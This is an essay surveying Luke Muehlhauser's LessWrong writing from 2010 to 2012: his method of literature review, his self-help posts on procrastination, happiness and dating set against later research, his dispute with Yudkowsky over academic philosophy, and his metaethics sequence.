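# Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong writing, 2010 to 2012

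## The author, the site and the literature-review post

Luke Muehlhauser is a writer and researcher who posted on the website LessWrong as lukeprog, mostly between 2010 and 2012. The posts covered self-help, moral philosophy and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many ended with a long list of academic references. In the same years Muehlhauser went from blogging about atheism to running the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk that changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

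Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog on human reasoning, in 2009. Readers comment at length and vote posts up or down. Many of the early posts belong to Yudkowsky's Sequences, which are series of posts meant to be read in order, on cognitive bias, probability, language and free will. Yudkowsky also worked at the Singularity Institute on what he called Friendly AI, a very powerful AI whose goals are good for people. The site was closely tied to this work. In a comment under Muehlhauser's *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011), Yudkowsky wrote that he valued posts on the site by how far they helped to build a Friendly AI, drew people into "the human project" or permanently cleared up a confusion.

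Before joining LessWrong, Muehlhauser had written more than 1,000 posts on a personal atheism blog. By Muehlhauser's own account, almost none were original, since most summarised what experts had said. At the end of March 2011, Muehlhauser was still doing philosophy only in spare time. The Computer History Museum's short biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists the next public role, executive director of the Singularity Institute, and credits Muehlhauser with dozens of articles on subjects that include the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines that improve the design of machines. The author's note to Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013) describes Muehlhauser as a former executive director of MIRI and a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. Neither biography says when these roles began. The museum's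 uses the name the Institute had before it became MIRI in 2013, which suggests that the directorship began before then.

### Scholarship as a method

Yudkowsky had named scholarship as one of twelve virtues of rationality. In *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship*, from early 2011, Muehlhauser complained that LessWrong users did not practise it enough. His lead examples came from public debates about God. In one, Bart Ehrman, an agnostic, repeated David Hume's argument that nobody can demonstrate a past miracle. His opponent, the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, put Bayes' theorem on a slide and pointed out that Ehrman had considered only how improbable a miracle is beforehand, and not how probable the evidence would be with and without one. Ehrman had no answer, although J. H. Sobel's book *Logic and Theism* contains one. Muehlhauser also criticised a recent post by Yudkowsky on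 procrastination for relying on introspection and skipping the existing research.

One reader followed the link to that research and was unimpressed. The chapter mostly cited casual surveys, subjective description and "fuzzy labeling", and the reader doubted that anyone could check such categories the way a biologist can check the markings and call of a tree frog. Muehlhauser replied that psychology is soft because its subject is so complicated, and asked whether Yudkowsky's post was any more precise than the controlled experiments in the book. The reader had not found any controlled experiments and asked for a page number. The reader's objection points to a real weakness in the approach, because a literature can be large and peer-reviewed and still establish little. Another commenter objected that reaching the state of the art in every subject one wants to discuss takes more time than most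 people have.

Muehlhauser's *Scholarship: How to Do It Efficiently*, posted on 9 May 2011, is in effect an answer to the complaint about cost. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Find out what the field calls the question. Muehlhauser took months to discover that psychologists treat scientific self-help as "the psychology of adjustment". The neuroscience of desire turned out to belong to neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, and not to the study of emotion.
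2. Look for review articles from the past five years, or better, a recent edited volume of them. Several authors are safer than one, because a beginner should avoid learning only one researcher's perspective. For basic questions an introductory textbook will do.
3. Take from these the key terms, the open and solved problems, the important studies and the names of the people working on them.
4. Go through those people's publication lists, read abstracts on Google Scholar and choose the papers that need a closer look. University library computers, friends elsewhere or an email to the author will get round most paywalls.
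5. Skim the chosen papers for the information wanted and for obvious faults in design or argument. If a paper stays out of reach, guess how much weight it deserves from the abstract, the researcher's history and other people's responses.
6. Email researchers one or two very specific questions about their recent work, and write up the results for everyone else.

Muehlhauser was spending over $150 a month on books at the time, and wrote of consuming "whole fields of knowledge in mere weeks". A commenter with more than ten years of self-teaching objected strongly, having spent nearly two years of rigorous study on mathematics and more than six months on antenna design alone. The commenter suggested downloading a university's postgraduate exams in the subject, and said that anyone who could not answer half the questions had not mastered it. Muehlhauser replied that he had never claimed mastery.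 He aimed to understand a field well enough to extract the information he wanted, and "division of labor" could take care of the rest. That is a fair defence, but someone who could not pass the exam has to trust the reviewers' judgement about which studies are sound. Muehlhauser partly admitted this in the same post, warning that a good edited volume is no protection when the entire field is "mostly misguided".

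If textbooks are the way in, somebody has to say which ones are good. Muehlhauser posted *The Best Textbooks on Every Subject* on 16 January 2011 and invited readers to recommend a favourite, on condition that they had read at least two others on the same subject, named them and explained why the favourite was better. The conditions came from experience. A popular LessWrong author had recommended Bertrand Russell's *A History of Western Philosophy* and then admitted to having read little else in the area. (Muehlhauser preferred Norman Melchert's *The Great Conversation*, as more accurate than Russell and easier to read than the other histories.)

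By February 2017 the list held about fifty recommendations, six of them Muehlhauser's and more than twenty in mathematics and statistics. The rules keep out people who have read only one book, but they do not settle disagreements. One reader recommends Griffiths on electrodynamics, for example, and another prefers Purcell. The rules also allow possible self-promotion, since a user called joshkaufman recommended Kaufman's *The Personal MBA*. The list reached readers outside LessWrong too. In *Less Wrong: The Best Textbooks on Every Subject*, Foci for Analysis (2012) shared it on the link-sharing site MetaFilter, where 172 users marked the post as a favourite. The habit of reading the literature first seems to have spread less well. *Literature Review for Academic Outsiders*, a later LessWrong guide, was written by someone who had earlier complained that most writers on the site probably did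 not know how to do a literature review.

### The crash course on motivation

These habits produced the typical lukeprog post: a question, a search through textbooks and papers, a summary with dozens of references and a list of recommendations. The self-help posts followed this pattern closely. The most ambitious example is "A Crash Course in the Neuroscience of Human Motivation", from 19 August 2011, although it ends with open research questions rather than advice. Muehlhauser wrote it as groundwork for a series on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. By then he had published 21 shorter preparatory posts and four posts in the series itself.

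The post runs to about 20 pages and cites more than fifty works. Muehlhauser said in a footnote that much of it summarises and paraphrases one of them, Paul Glimcher's *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*. That is a single-author book, the sort of source that *Scholarship* advises beginners not to start from.

The account begins with two older theories of choice. Economists model people as if they maximise expected utility, that is, as if they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Computer scientists have a humbler method, reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with guesses and corrects them by trial and error. A program learning noughts and crosses keeps an estimate V(s) of its chance of winning from each position s. After a move that leads to position s′, it updates the estimate:

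V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. Each estimate moves a little towards the estimate for the position that followed. If the opponent never changes and α shrinks in the right way, the estimates converge to the true probabilities.

Surprisingly, neurons seem to do something similar. Wolfram Schultz recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys that heard a tone before water came from a spout. At first the neurons fired in bursts when the water arrived, but with practice they did so at the tone instead. They burst again at the water if it came without a tone, and their firing dropped below its normal rate when no water followed the tone. Their firing therefore tracked the gap between expected and actual reward, which corresponds to the bracketed difference in the formula.

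Other experiments studied the moment of choice. Tanji and Evarts taught monkeys that a light meant either pushing or pulling would soon be rewarded. When the light came on, the neurons for both movements became weakly active. When a second cue showed which movement would be rewarded, its neurons doubled their firing rate and the others dropped back to baseline, as if the monkey had gone from even odds to certainty. Louie and Glimcher offered two monkeys 0.13 millilitres of juice now or 0.2 millilitres after a few seconds. Each monkey's discount rate for the delayed juice matched the rate at which its neurons' firing fell off.

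Muehlhauser used such results to describe how the brain makes choices. Firing rates encode the expected utility of each option relative to the others, with some random noise, and the option with the strongest signal is chosen. Because the coding is relative and noisy, mistakes should become more common as the number of options grows. The brain also values things relative to a reference point and has no access to their objective value, so shoppers will pay more for shoes they expected to buy. Muehlhauser thought this mattered for Friendly AI, since people do not really know what they want and the mechanism that produces their desires might help explain it.

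Readers were enthusiastic but also found errors. The first version misstated the independence axiom of expected utility theory, describing it as being about adding a bit of apple to an apple. A commenter explained that it concerns gambles. Under the axiom, anyone who prefers an apple to an orange must also prefer a 72% chance of the apple to a 72% chance of the orange, if the other 28% brings the same thing in both cases. Muehlhauser rewrote the passage using the commenter's example. Another reader caught a false description of how dopamine neurons respond to larger rewards, and Muehlhauser admitted he was "completely wrong about this one".

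Some objections were more serious. Muehlhauser had illustrated choice overload with a famous supermarket study in which 30% of shoppers bought jam after seeing 6 flavours and only 3% after seeing 24. A commenter pointed to a review by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues, which found that extra options made no important difference on average across all the studies. The post now mentions failed replications but still presents the jam study as preliminary evidence. Muehlhauser had also concluded that utilities are real numbers from 0 to 1,000, in units of nerve impulses per second. One reader objected that the firing rate of single cells is an outdated measure, because the brain often encodes quantities across groups of neurons. Another complained that his account did not match what LessWrong meant by utility. Muehlhauser added a note about the word "utility" but did not change the numbers.

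### The quarrel over academic philosophy

Muehlhauser ends the crash course by claiming that anyone who has read that far probably knows more about how human values work than almost every professional metaethicist. One commenter wondered whether metaethicists were even trying to describe human motivation. Readers had already covered much of this in March 2011, when Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky argued about whether academic philosophy was worth anyone's time.

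Yudkowsky advised against reading mainstream philosophy. He expected it to teach "very bad habits of thought" and believed that people could get by with whatever philosophy they picked up from books on AI. In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, Muehlhauser replied that the site's positions had been standard in one part of the discipline for half a century. W. V. Quine, a Harvard philosopher, treated philosophy as continuous with science and the theory of knowledge as part of psychology, and dismissed endless arguments over the meaning of vague words. Hundreds of philosophers still took this approach.

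Muehlhauser then listed more than twenty useful contributions from academic philosophers. Two of them are hard to dismiss. Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout's 2004 book on improving human judgement covers much the same ground as LessWrong's posts on bias, and came out about two years before Yudkowsky began writing them. Yudkowsky's own proposal for Friendly AI, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It relies on reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree. Muehlhauser thought it was a double standard to praise such ideas on LessWrong but call them useless when they appeared in a philosophy book.

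Yudkowsky replied that he had invented his positions as his work on Friendly AI required them, and had looked up the closest positions in philosophy afterwards. He said the philosophers' versions rested on different premises and were "never quite exactly right" for his purpose, and that some ideas are easier to reinvent than to look up and modify. Muehlhauser accepted this and declared the disagreement resolved. It probably was, because the two had been answering different questions. A resemblance between LessWrong and Quine shows that the literature contained usable ideas, but not that Yudkowsky needed them. One commenter had urged both sides to taboo the word "useful" (LessWrong jargon for replacing a disputed word with a description of what the speaker means by it), and doing so would have made the exchange much shorter.

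Other readers doubted the comparison with Quine. One objected that Quine only wanted to find out how humans learn, whereas LessWrong starts from how a perfectly rational being would learn and then tries to bring humans closer to it. A professional philosopher posting as djc called the site's outlook "logical empiricism with a computational twist", closer to Rudolf Carnap, whose movement tried to rebuild knowledge from logic and observation. djc also defended isolation, arguing that people who work apart make mistakes and repeat old discoveries but also come up with new ideas. Another commenter gave an example of such a mistake. Yudkowsky had written that someone looking at a green cup sees a picture in the visual cortex. The commenter answered that the person sees a cup, on a table, and that putting the picture inside the head only raises the question of who is looking at it. Daniel Dennett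 had already criticised that model of perception as the "Cartesian Theatre".

Eight days after defending philosophy, Muehlhauser attacked it. *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* acknowledges that some philosophers do good work, naming Dennett and Nick Bostrom, but complains that such work makes up too little of the field. Muehlhauser argued that philosophers rely on intuitions without asking how brains produce them, a criticism the later metaethics posts apply to the search for definitions. Muehlhauser added that even the naturalists spend their time re-arguing basics and reinterpreting dead authors, that many lack training in cognitive science or AI, and that journals favour established positions. These were offered as hypotheses based on thousands of hours of reading, and the figure of 95% for the philosophy "that isn't useful to me" is a personal impression rather than a count.

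The best reply to the general charge against philosophy is that people call a problem philosophical while nobody knows how to solve it. Physics and linguistics left the discipline once they had their own methods. On that view, philosophy has a poor record of settled questions partly because the settled ones are counted under other fields, and comparing its output with that of neuroscience is unfair. *In defense of philosophy*, a LessWrong post of December 2015, makes the weaker point that every group has some crazy subgroups. That may excuse the more obscure continental writers, but it does not answer the criticism of intuition.

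Muehlhauser's remedy was to keep LessWrong's way of thinking but follow academic conventions by writing short articles, using standard terms and citing the relevant literature. djc thought it "perfectly healthy" for people on the site to mostly ignore professional philosophy, but also gave evidence for the remedy. djc had sent Yudkowsky's long paper on timeless decision theory, a new account of rational choice, to five of the world's leading decision theorists. Those who answered had clearly not grasped the main idea, and djc blamed the paper.

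## The Science of Winning at Life: self-help from psychology research

The self-help series applied the literature-review method to everyday problems. *The Science of Winning at Life* was meant to summarise "scientifically-backed advice" on productivity, relationships and emotions. It has seven posts, in this reading order:

1. *Scientific Self-Help* (20 January 2011)
2. *How to Beat Procrastination* (5 February 2011)
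3. *My Algorithm for Beating Procrastination* (10 February 2012)
4. *How to Be Happy* (17 March 2011)
5. *The Good News of Situationist Psychology* (1 April 2011)
6. *The Power of Reinforcement* (21 June 2012)
7. *Rational Romantic Relationships, Part 1* (5 November 2011), written with Minda Myers and Hugh Ristik

Two of the posts come from 2012, when Muehlhauser was already an executive director, which complicates the common account that Muehlhauser moved from self-help to AI. The one on reinforcement takes several examples from the Singularity Institute's staff and donors. The series grew out of an abandoned book, *Scientific Self Help*. Muehlhauser found the rewards of a book too distant and uncertain, and broke it into articles that would bring some appreciation immediately.

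### A warning about the evidence

The first post is the most sceptical. Muehlhauser called much of the self-help industry a sham and wrote to researchers to ask what was known. Wayne Weiten, co-author of the textbook that Muehlhauser recommends above every other self-help book, replied that Muehlhauser was looking for substance in "a black hole of empirical research". Weiten suspected that self-help and time-management writers avoid testing their methods because bad results would hurt sales, and added that proper trials are difficult and expensive. Piers Steel, a leading researcher on procrastination, was more hopeful. He said he would bet everything he owned on goal setting, because motivation researchers had studied it about a thousand times, but that very little work dealt directly with procrastination. He was still building a laboratory to compare the remedies.

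Muehlhauser's advice in that post mostly respects these limits. He labels the productivity tips as professional opinion and cites experiments for the study tips. The main study tips, to test yourself repeatedly and to leave at least a day between sessions, have held up well. John Dunlosky and colleagues (2013) rated ten study techniques in *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques*, and only self-testing and spaced practice got the top rating.

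The later posts are less careful. In *How to Beat Procrastination*, Muehlhauser wrote that 39 studies show low expectancy of success to be a major cause of procrastination, but the footnote describes a correlation. Procrastinating may instead lower people's confidence. The same post suggests, without references, giving up wheat and other grains and using modafinil (a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness) "as necessary", saying that such things have worked for many people. *How to Be Happy* does better. It warns that correlation is not enough, and a footnote lists the methods it leaves out as disputed, including expressive writing and house plants. But Muehlhauser based its ranking of the remaining methods on his "own reading of the literature".

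### The procrastination equation

Most of the procrastination advice comes from Steel's book *The Procrastination Equation*. Behind it is temporal motivation theory, Steel's theory that motivation rises with expected reward and falls with delay and impulsiveness:

motivation = (expectancy × value) / (constant + impulsiveness × delay)

Expectancy is how likely a person thinks it is that the effort will pay off. Steel's example is Eddie, a salesman who has had so many rejections that he tidies his desk instead of calling clients. Value covers both the pleasantness of the task and the worth of its results, and it is low for Valerie, who has to write a dull essay on municipal politics. Delay is the time until the reward arrives. Impulsiveness measures how strongly delay saps motivation, and can differ from task to task. It is the problem of Tom, who keeps putting off booking a hotel because other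 things seem more urgent. The constant stops motivation from becoming infinite as the delay approaches zero. (Muehlhauser mentions it only in a footnote.)

An invented example shows how this produces a last-minute rush. Suppose an essay has a value of 10, the student's expectancy is 0.5, impulsiveness is 0.2 per day and the constant is 1. Only the delay changes as the deadline approaches. Sixty days before the deadline, motivation is 5 / (1 + 12), or about 0.38. Two days before, it is 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6. If the motivation to spend an evening with friends is always 1.8, because the reward is immediate, the student will choose the friends every evening until about 9 days before the deadline. If impulsiveness were halved, the student would start the essay about 18 days before.

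Muehlhauser assumed that people can seldom shorten the delay and offered methods for the other three terms. To raise expectancy, he recommended setting a series of challenging but achievable goals, spending time with optimistic people, and practising mental contrasting, which means imagining the goal and then the present obstacles to it. To raise value, he recommended making a dull task harder until it is absorbing, connecting it to something you care about, or rewarding yourself for finishing. To counter impulsiveness, he recommended splitting the work into small goals with early deadlines and committing in advance, for example by unplugging the router. The website stickK lets users stake money on a goal, and Muehlhauser suggested sending any forfeited money to an organisation you hate.

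Readers questioned the rewards in particular. Muehlhauser used frozen yogurt as a bribe, and one commenter argued that this means withholding yogurt you could have had anyway, which makes you resent the task even more. Another had tried a reward system and found that it replaced the original motivation, so that motivation vanished whenever the rewards stopped. The same commenter doubted that the equation's four terms cover every case, because some experienced meditators can enjoy any task, do not fear failure and have excellent concentration, but still do nothing because every action seems empty to them.

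### The four-step algorithm

A year later Muehlhauser turned the theory into a routine, described in *My Algorithm for Beating Procrastination* after three months of practice:

1. Notice that you are procrastinating.
2. Guess which term of the equation is causing the most trouble, leaving out any you have already tackled.
3. Try several methods aimed at that term.
4. If you are still procrastinating, go back to step 2.

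In the second step, if the task has low value, poor odds of success and a distant reward, Muehlhauser first checks whether it is worth doing at all. Muehlhauser had taken up German lessons to prepare for a philosophy doctorate, but dropped them after deciding they were not worth doing.

P. J. Eby, who wrote about motivation on LessWrong, compared the theory to telling someone with a broken-down car that engines need fuel, air, ignition and compression, which is true but less useful than a mechanic's manual. Muehlhauser called this "a fair criticism", likened the theory to a low-resolution brain scan that shows where to look, and promised to cover the mechanisms in later posts. Only the reinforcement post followed in this series, and it covers rewarding behaviour, not why someone avoids a task they want to do.

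Another commenter objected to step 2. Since the equation implies that improving any term raises motivation, the commenter argued, the procrastinator should work on whichever term is easiest to change, which may not be the weakest. The commenter's example was the United States, which for most of its history had plenty of land and too little labour, but expanded to the Pacific because land was so much easier to acquire. Yudkowsky answered with calculus, saying that in a product of positive numbers, adding a fixed amount to the smallest has the largest effect. The essay example seems to support him, since adding 0.1 to expectancy raises motivation by 20% and adding 0.1 to value raises it by only 1%. But expectancy is a probability and the scale for value is arbitrary, so the two additions are not equal in any meaningful sense. A 20% increase in either term has the same effect. The commenter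 was therefore right, and the equation gives no reason to begin with the weakest term.

A third commenter thought the mathematics didn't matter because nobody is really multiplying anything. The commenter saw the equation as a checklist that helps people think of things to try, which is probably the most defensible way to use it.

The post's only evidence that the routine works is Muehlhauser's own experience, and the first critic suggested that a challenging new job and a placebo effect would explain the improvement just as well. One reader used a better test, logging the hours spent on real work, and found that the Pomodoro method, which divides work into timed blocks, raised them from roughly four a day to five. The reader reported not feeling the improvement and said it would have gone unnoticed without the log.

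### Happiness, surroundings, rewards and dating

*How to Be Happy* lists its advice roughly from most to least important. It first recommends professional help for people with serious problems such as depression. The skills of extroversion come next, including dressing decently and making small talk, followed by self-esteem and optimism, agreeableness, and conscientiousness. Gratitude, a sense of purpose, a more fulfilling job, and a better relationship or a different partner rank lower. The list ends with outdoor exercise, absorbing tasks, mindfulness, and buying less.

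Personality ranks so high because extroverted, agreeable and conscientious people tend to be happier. This does not show that training someone in these traits will make them happier, and Muehlhauser admitted that scientists knew little about how to increase empathy, the main ingredient of agreeableness. The post also attributes about half the variance in happiness to genes. This figure describes differences between people in the groups studied and does not mean that half of anyone's happiness is fixed.

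In the first footnote to his March 2011 post about gratitude and small talk, Muehlhauser put the chance that the human species will survive this century at "about a 50/50", as an example of pessimism that does not affect his mood. The note gives no reasons and does not mention AI, but it shows that he was already thinking about extinction.

The post on situationism followed two weeks later, when Muehlhauser had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute for two days. Situationists hold that circumstances often influence behaviour more than character does. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, for instance, ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an authority told them to. Muehlhauser considered situationism good news because people can change their circumstances, and he recommended living with other rationalists. One commenter replied that character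 predicts behaviour quite well once researchers average over many occasions. Another pointed out that Milgram showed a situation changing what people do at the time, not changing them permanently. The post also cites Philip Zimbardo's prison simulation, but *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Thibault Le Texier, 2019) later used archival records to show that the experimenters had coached the guards.

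*The Power of Reinforcement* is about changing other people's behaviour. A reinforcer is anything that accompanies an act and makes it more likely to happen again. Muehlhauser advises giving small reinforcers immediately and ignoring bad behaviour instead of criticising it. In the opening story, Yudkowsky says he has been unusually pleasant for three weeks because two colleagues fed him an M&M whenever he said something nice. Some readers disliked the idea of being trained like this. One said that praise usually felt like a mild punishment, so anyone using the method should check that the reward is something the other person wants.

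The relationships post drew by far the most comments, more than 1,500. Muehlhauser, Myers and Ristik first describe the options, from celibacy to polyamory (having several partners with everyone's knowledge), and encourage readers to choose one deliberately. They then list what makes people attractive, such as living nearby, similarity and good looks. Their most original suggestion is to aim for variance in how people react, because only the few who are strongly attracted matter in dating. Goth clothes, for example, may put off most people but attract a few very strongly.

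They also repeated the complaint that women say they want nice men but date "jerks". A reader whose partnered male acquaintances were not jerks found this bewildering and asked for research. Another commenter sorted the available studies into "completely useless", such as surveys of what women say they want, and "mostly useless", such as findings that disagreeable people have more sexual partners. Those findings held for both sexes, and agreeable people may have fewer partners simply because their relationships last. Muehlhauser's dating advice for straight men also drew the complaint that it made LessWrong look like a place where men discuss how to manipulate women.

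At least one of the attraction findings was already in doubt. The authors say that people are more likely to marry someone with a similar-sounding name. Uri Simonsohn's *Spurious?* (2011) reanalysed such data and traced the pattern to other causes. For instance, names cluster by ethnic group, and people often marry within their own group. The authors promised further posts with a plan of action, but they never published a Part 2.

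### How the advice has held up

Muehlhauser wrote just before psychologists began to worry seriously about results that nobody could replicate. Many now register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2023) applied these standards in *A Systematic Review of the Strength of Evidence for the Most Commonly Recommended Happiness Strategies in Mainstream Media*. The review covered five strategies that Muehlhauser also recommends: gratitude, socialising, mindfulness or meditation, exercise and time in nature. Screening the published experiments for sample size and advance registration left only 57, and Folk and Dunn concluded that some of the advice lacks a strong scientific foundation. Their second review, *How Can People Become Happier?* (2024), found better support for being more sociable, which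 fits the high priority Muehlhauser gave to social skills.

Muehlhauser claimed that income has little correlation with happiness above the poverty line. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) tested whether happiness plateaus as income rises, using reports that 33,391 employed Americans gave by smartphone at random moments. For most people happiness kept rising with income, and it levelled off, at around $100,000 a year, only among the least happy fifth or so. The effect was small, with median happiness differing by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. So Muehlhauser was right that the correlation is weak but wrong to suggest that money stops mattering once people escape poverty. Money also increased happiness in an experiment by Ryan Dwyer and Dunn (2022), *Wealth Redistribution Promotes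 Happiness*, which followed 200 people who received $10,000 each and 100 who did not. The recipients became happier, especially in poorer countries.

Muehlhauser said of writing down five things to be grateful for each day, "It sounds childish, but it works." It does work, but most people would struggle to notice the effect. In *Thankful for the Little Things* (2016), Don Davis and colleagues combined the available experiments and found that gratitude exercises improved well-being by 0.17 standard deviations more than neutral activities did.

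The evidence for mindfulness is somewhat stronger, at least for people with symptoms to relieve. *Meditation Programs for Psychological Stress and Well-being* (Madhav Goyal and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 47 trials with 3,515 participants. After about eight weeks, mindfulness programmes reduced anxiety by 0.38 standard deviations and depression by 0.30 compared with placebo-like activities. They did no better than active treatments such as exercise or drugs.

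Muehlhauser cited *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, on committing in advance. They studied 99 professionals who had to write three papers for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, and the other could set its own, with a penalty for lateness. Most people in the second class chose deadlines before the last possible day, although the only benefit was discipline. They still got lower grades than the first class. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2020), by Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman, also found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines among students, but the deadlines did not make them more likely to finish.

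Staking money has better support. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not.

Mental contrasting also seems to help, although most of the evidence concerns a version that adds "if this happens, I will do that" plans. Guoxia Wang, Yi Wang and Xiaosong Gai (2021) pooled 24 results from 15,907 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions on Goal Attainment*. They found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, but the true effect is probably smaller because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Muehlhauser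 may have recommended the exercise to the wrong people, though. He lists it as a cure for low expectancy, so the people most likely to try it are those who, like Eddie, don't expect to succeed. A commenter under *My Algorithm for Beating Procrastination* noted that it strengthens commitment in people who already expect to succeed and may weaken it in people who don't.

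## No-Nonsense Metaethics: what moral words mean

Whether we should eat animals is a question of applied ethics. A general rule for settling such questions, like "we should always produce the most pleasure", belongs to normative ethics. Metaethics covers what "should" means in that rule and what could make the rule correct.

Muehlhauser came to metaethics through AI. In an early-2011 post, he wrote that many experts expected an intelligence explosion within 50 to 200 years, and that someone would have to decide what values to give the AI. Yudkowsky's answer was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which relies on what people would want on reflection. But CEV depended on a theory of what "right" means, and Muehlhauser worried that the theory might be wrong. In the comments, he wrote that he wanted to solve such problems "in 15 years, not 20", and that he expected most philosophers to laugh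 at the idea.

This prediction expired in 2026. Muehlhauser had hedged it in the same discussion, doubting that he would have solutions in 15 years, mainly because nobody was likely to pay for 15 years of research. Readers suggested a visiting fellowship at the Singularity Institute, and by 1 April he had one. So the common account that ethics came first and AI later doesn't fit the metaethics posts well.

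Yudkowsky had a different reason for thinking 15 years was too long. He believed he had already explained what morality is made of, and that the remaining task was to work out how to extrapolate anyone's wishes from "the giant mess that is a human mind". Another commenter thought a sufficiently clear thinker could finish the job in a month.

By April Muehlhauser was more confident, and announced that much of metaethics could be solved immediately, depending on where one draws the field's boundary. The neuroscience of desire was only about two decades old, detailed theories reducing morality to natural facts dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and few philosophers consistently tabooed their words. The announcement opened a Sequence that had four posts in 2011 and gained a fifth in 2017. Its index page from August 2011, *No-Nonsense Metaethics*, describes the Sequence as a defence of a naturalistic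 approach, which explains morality without anything supernatural.

### From falling trees to moral words

The argument starts with an old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. Albert says yes, because by "sound" he means vibrations in the air. Barry says no, because he means an experience in someone's brain. They agree about everything that happens in the forest, but they could go on arguing without learning anything new about the tree. Albert could point out that a microphone makes a "sound file" with nobody around, and Barry could imagine aliens who cannot detect vibrations but still hear sounds in their heads.

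In the third post, from 16 May 2011, Muehlhauser wrote that a large part of moral philosophy is conceptual analysis, the search for a definition that fits our intuitions about when a word applies. Timothy Schroeder's book on desire, for example, raises eight objections to a theory that ties desires to dispositions to act. By Muehlhauser's count, seven of them rely on intuitions about the word. One involves imaginary aliens who have desires about the weather but no disposition to act on them. At the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser claimed, someone would taboo "desire" within 20 seconds.

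The main target is the philosopher Frank Jackson, an odd choice because Muehlhauser had just named him among the people whose work made progress possible, and Yudkowsky considered Jackson's theory the closest in academic philosophy to his own. Jackson thinks that moral words get their meaning from a network of platitudes. Some connect facts to moral verdicts (pain is bad), some connect moral ideas to each other (rights impose duties of respect), and others connect verdicts to motivation (people who judge an act right usually have some desire to do it). In his view, rightness is whatever property comes close enough to satisfying the whole network. Jackson starts with these platitudes because he thinks philosophers who want to address other people's concerns should use moral words to mean what those people mean.

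Muehlhauser replied that people are confused about what they mean and about which platitudes matter, so the debate will never end. The post lists eleven common definitions of "morally good", from producing the most pleasure to resisting entropy for as long as possible. This variety is a good reason not to expect a single precise definition, but it does not answer Jackson's point, because a philosopher who chooses a definition may answer a question that nobody asked.

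About two weeks later, in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Muehlhauser treated moral words the way Albert and Barry should have treated "sound". On this view moral words have many meanings, and each should be restated as a factual claim and then checked. Three invented conversations show how this works:

- Sam Harris, a neuroscientist, asks whether religious totalitarianism or the northern European welfare state is better. By "better" he means whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. The answer is the welfare state.
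- Peter Railton, a philosopher, asks whether capitalism is the best economic system. By "best" he means what a fully informed and ideally rational agent would approve of, if the agent wanted as much non-moral goodness as possible and counted everyone's interests equally. The answer is no.
- William Lane Craig, the theologian from the debates about God, asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities. By "ought" he means approved of by a just and loving God. Muehlhauser answers that no such being exists, so the definition does not refer to anything.

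The answer to Railton leaves much unsettled even after the words are defined. Muehlhauser gives no evidence about capitalism, and "non-moral goodness" is hardly clearer than "best". The method also applies only to people who use moral language to state facts. Someone who says "Stealing is wrong" to express disgust, or to tell others not to steal, has not made a claim anyone could check.

Muehlhauser handles the question of whether morality is objective in the same way, by separating three meanings of the word:

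| Moral facts are objective if they do not depend on | Harris's theory | Craig's theory |
|---|---|---|
| minds | no | no |
| the opinions of any sentient being | yes | no |
| the opinions of humans | yes | yes |

Craig often argues that morality cannot be objective without God, but his own theory is objective only in the weakest sense, as is a moral code based on the preferences of Washoe the chimpanzee. Muehlhauser suspected that Craig's audiences take him to mean something grander. In a footnote, he allowed that Craig might mean independence from the opinions of everyone except God, but Harris's theory would be objective in that sense too. This is the best use of the method in the Sequence, because Craig's argument depends on leaving "objective" vague.

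### Moore's question and Hume's gap

G. E. Moore's open question argument is harder to deal with. "He's an unmarried man, but is he a bachelor?" has an obvious answer, whereas "This produces the most pleasure, but is it good?" does not. Moore thought the second question would stay open if any other natural fact replaced pleasure, so he resisted identifying goodness with any natural fact.

Muehlhauser gave two replies. The first was that if a speaker has just announced that "good" will mean "producing the most pleasure", the question is closed for that conversation. This is true but does not answer Moore, who was asking about the word as people already use it. The second reply, which addresses that meaning, borrowed Yudkowsky's explanation that our intuitive idea of goodness corresponds to an enormous function we cannot inspect. Any short formula leaves something out, so the question still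 feels open. That would explain Moore's observation without non-natural facts, but it is a hypothesis about human minds that Muehlhauser never tested in the Sequence.

David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining how. Muehlhauser proposed asking them for the missing step. "If you want to lose weight, you ought to eat fewer calories than you burn" then becomes a prediction that eating less will make you more likely to get what you want. Other speakers might use "ought" to refer to well-being, as Harris does, or to the output of CEV. Muehlhauser argued that whatever they mean either refers ultimately to the world of mathematics and physics, which bridges the gap between *is* and *ought*, or refers to nothing.

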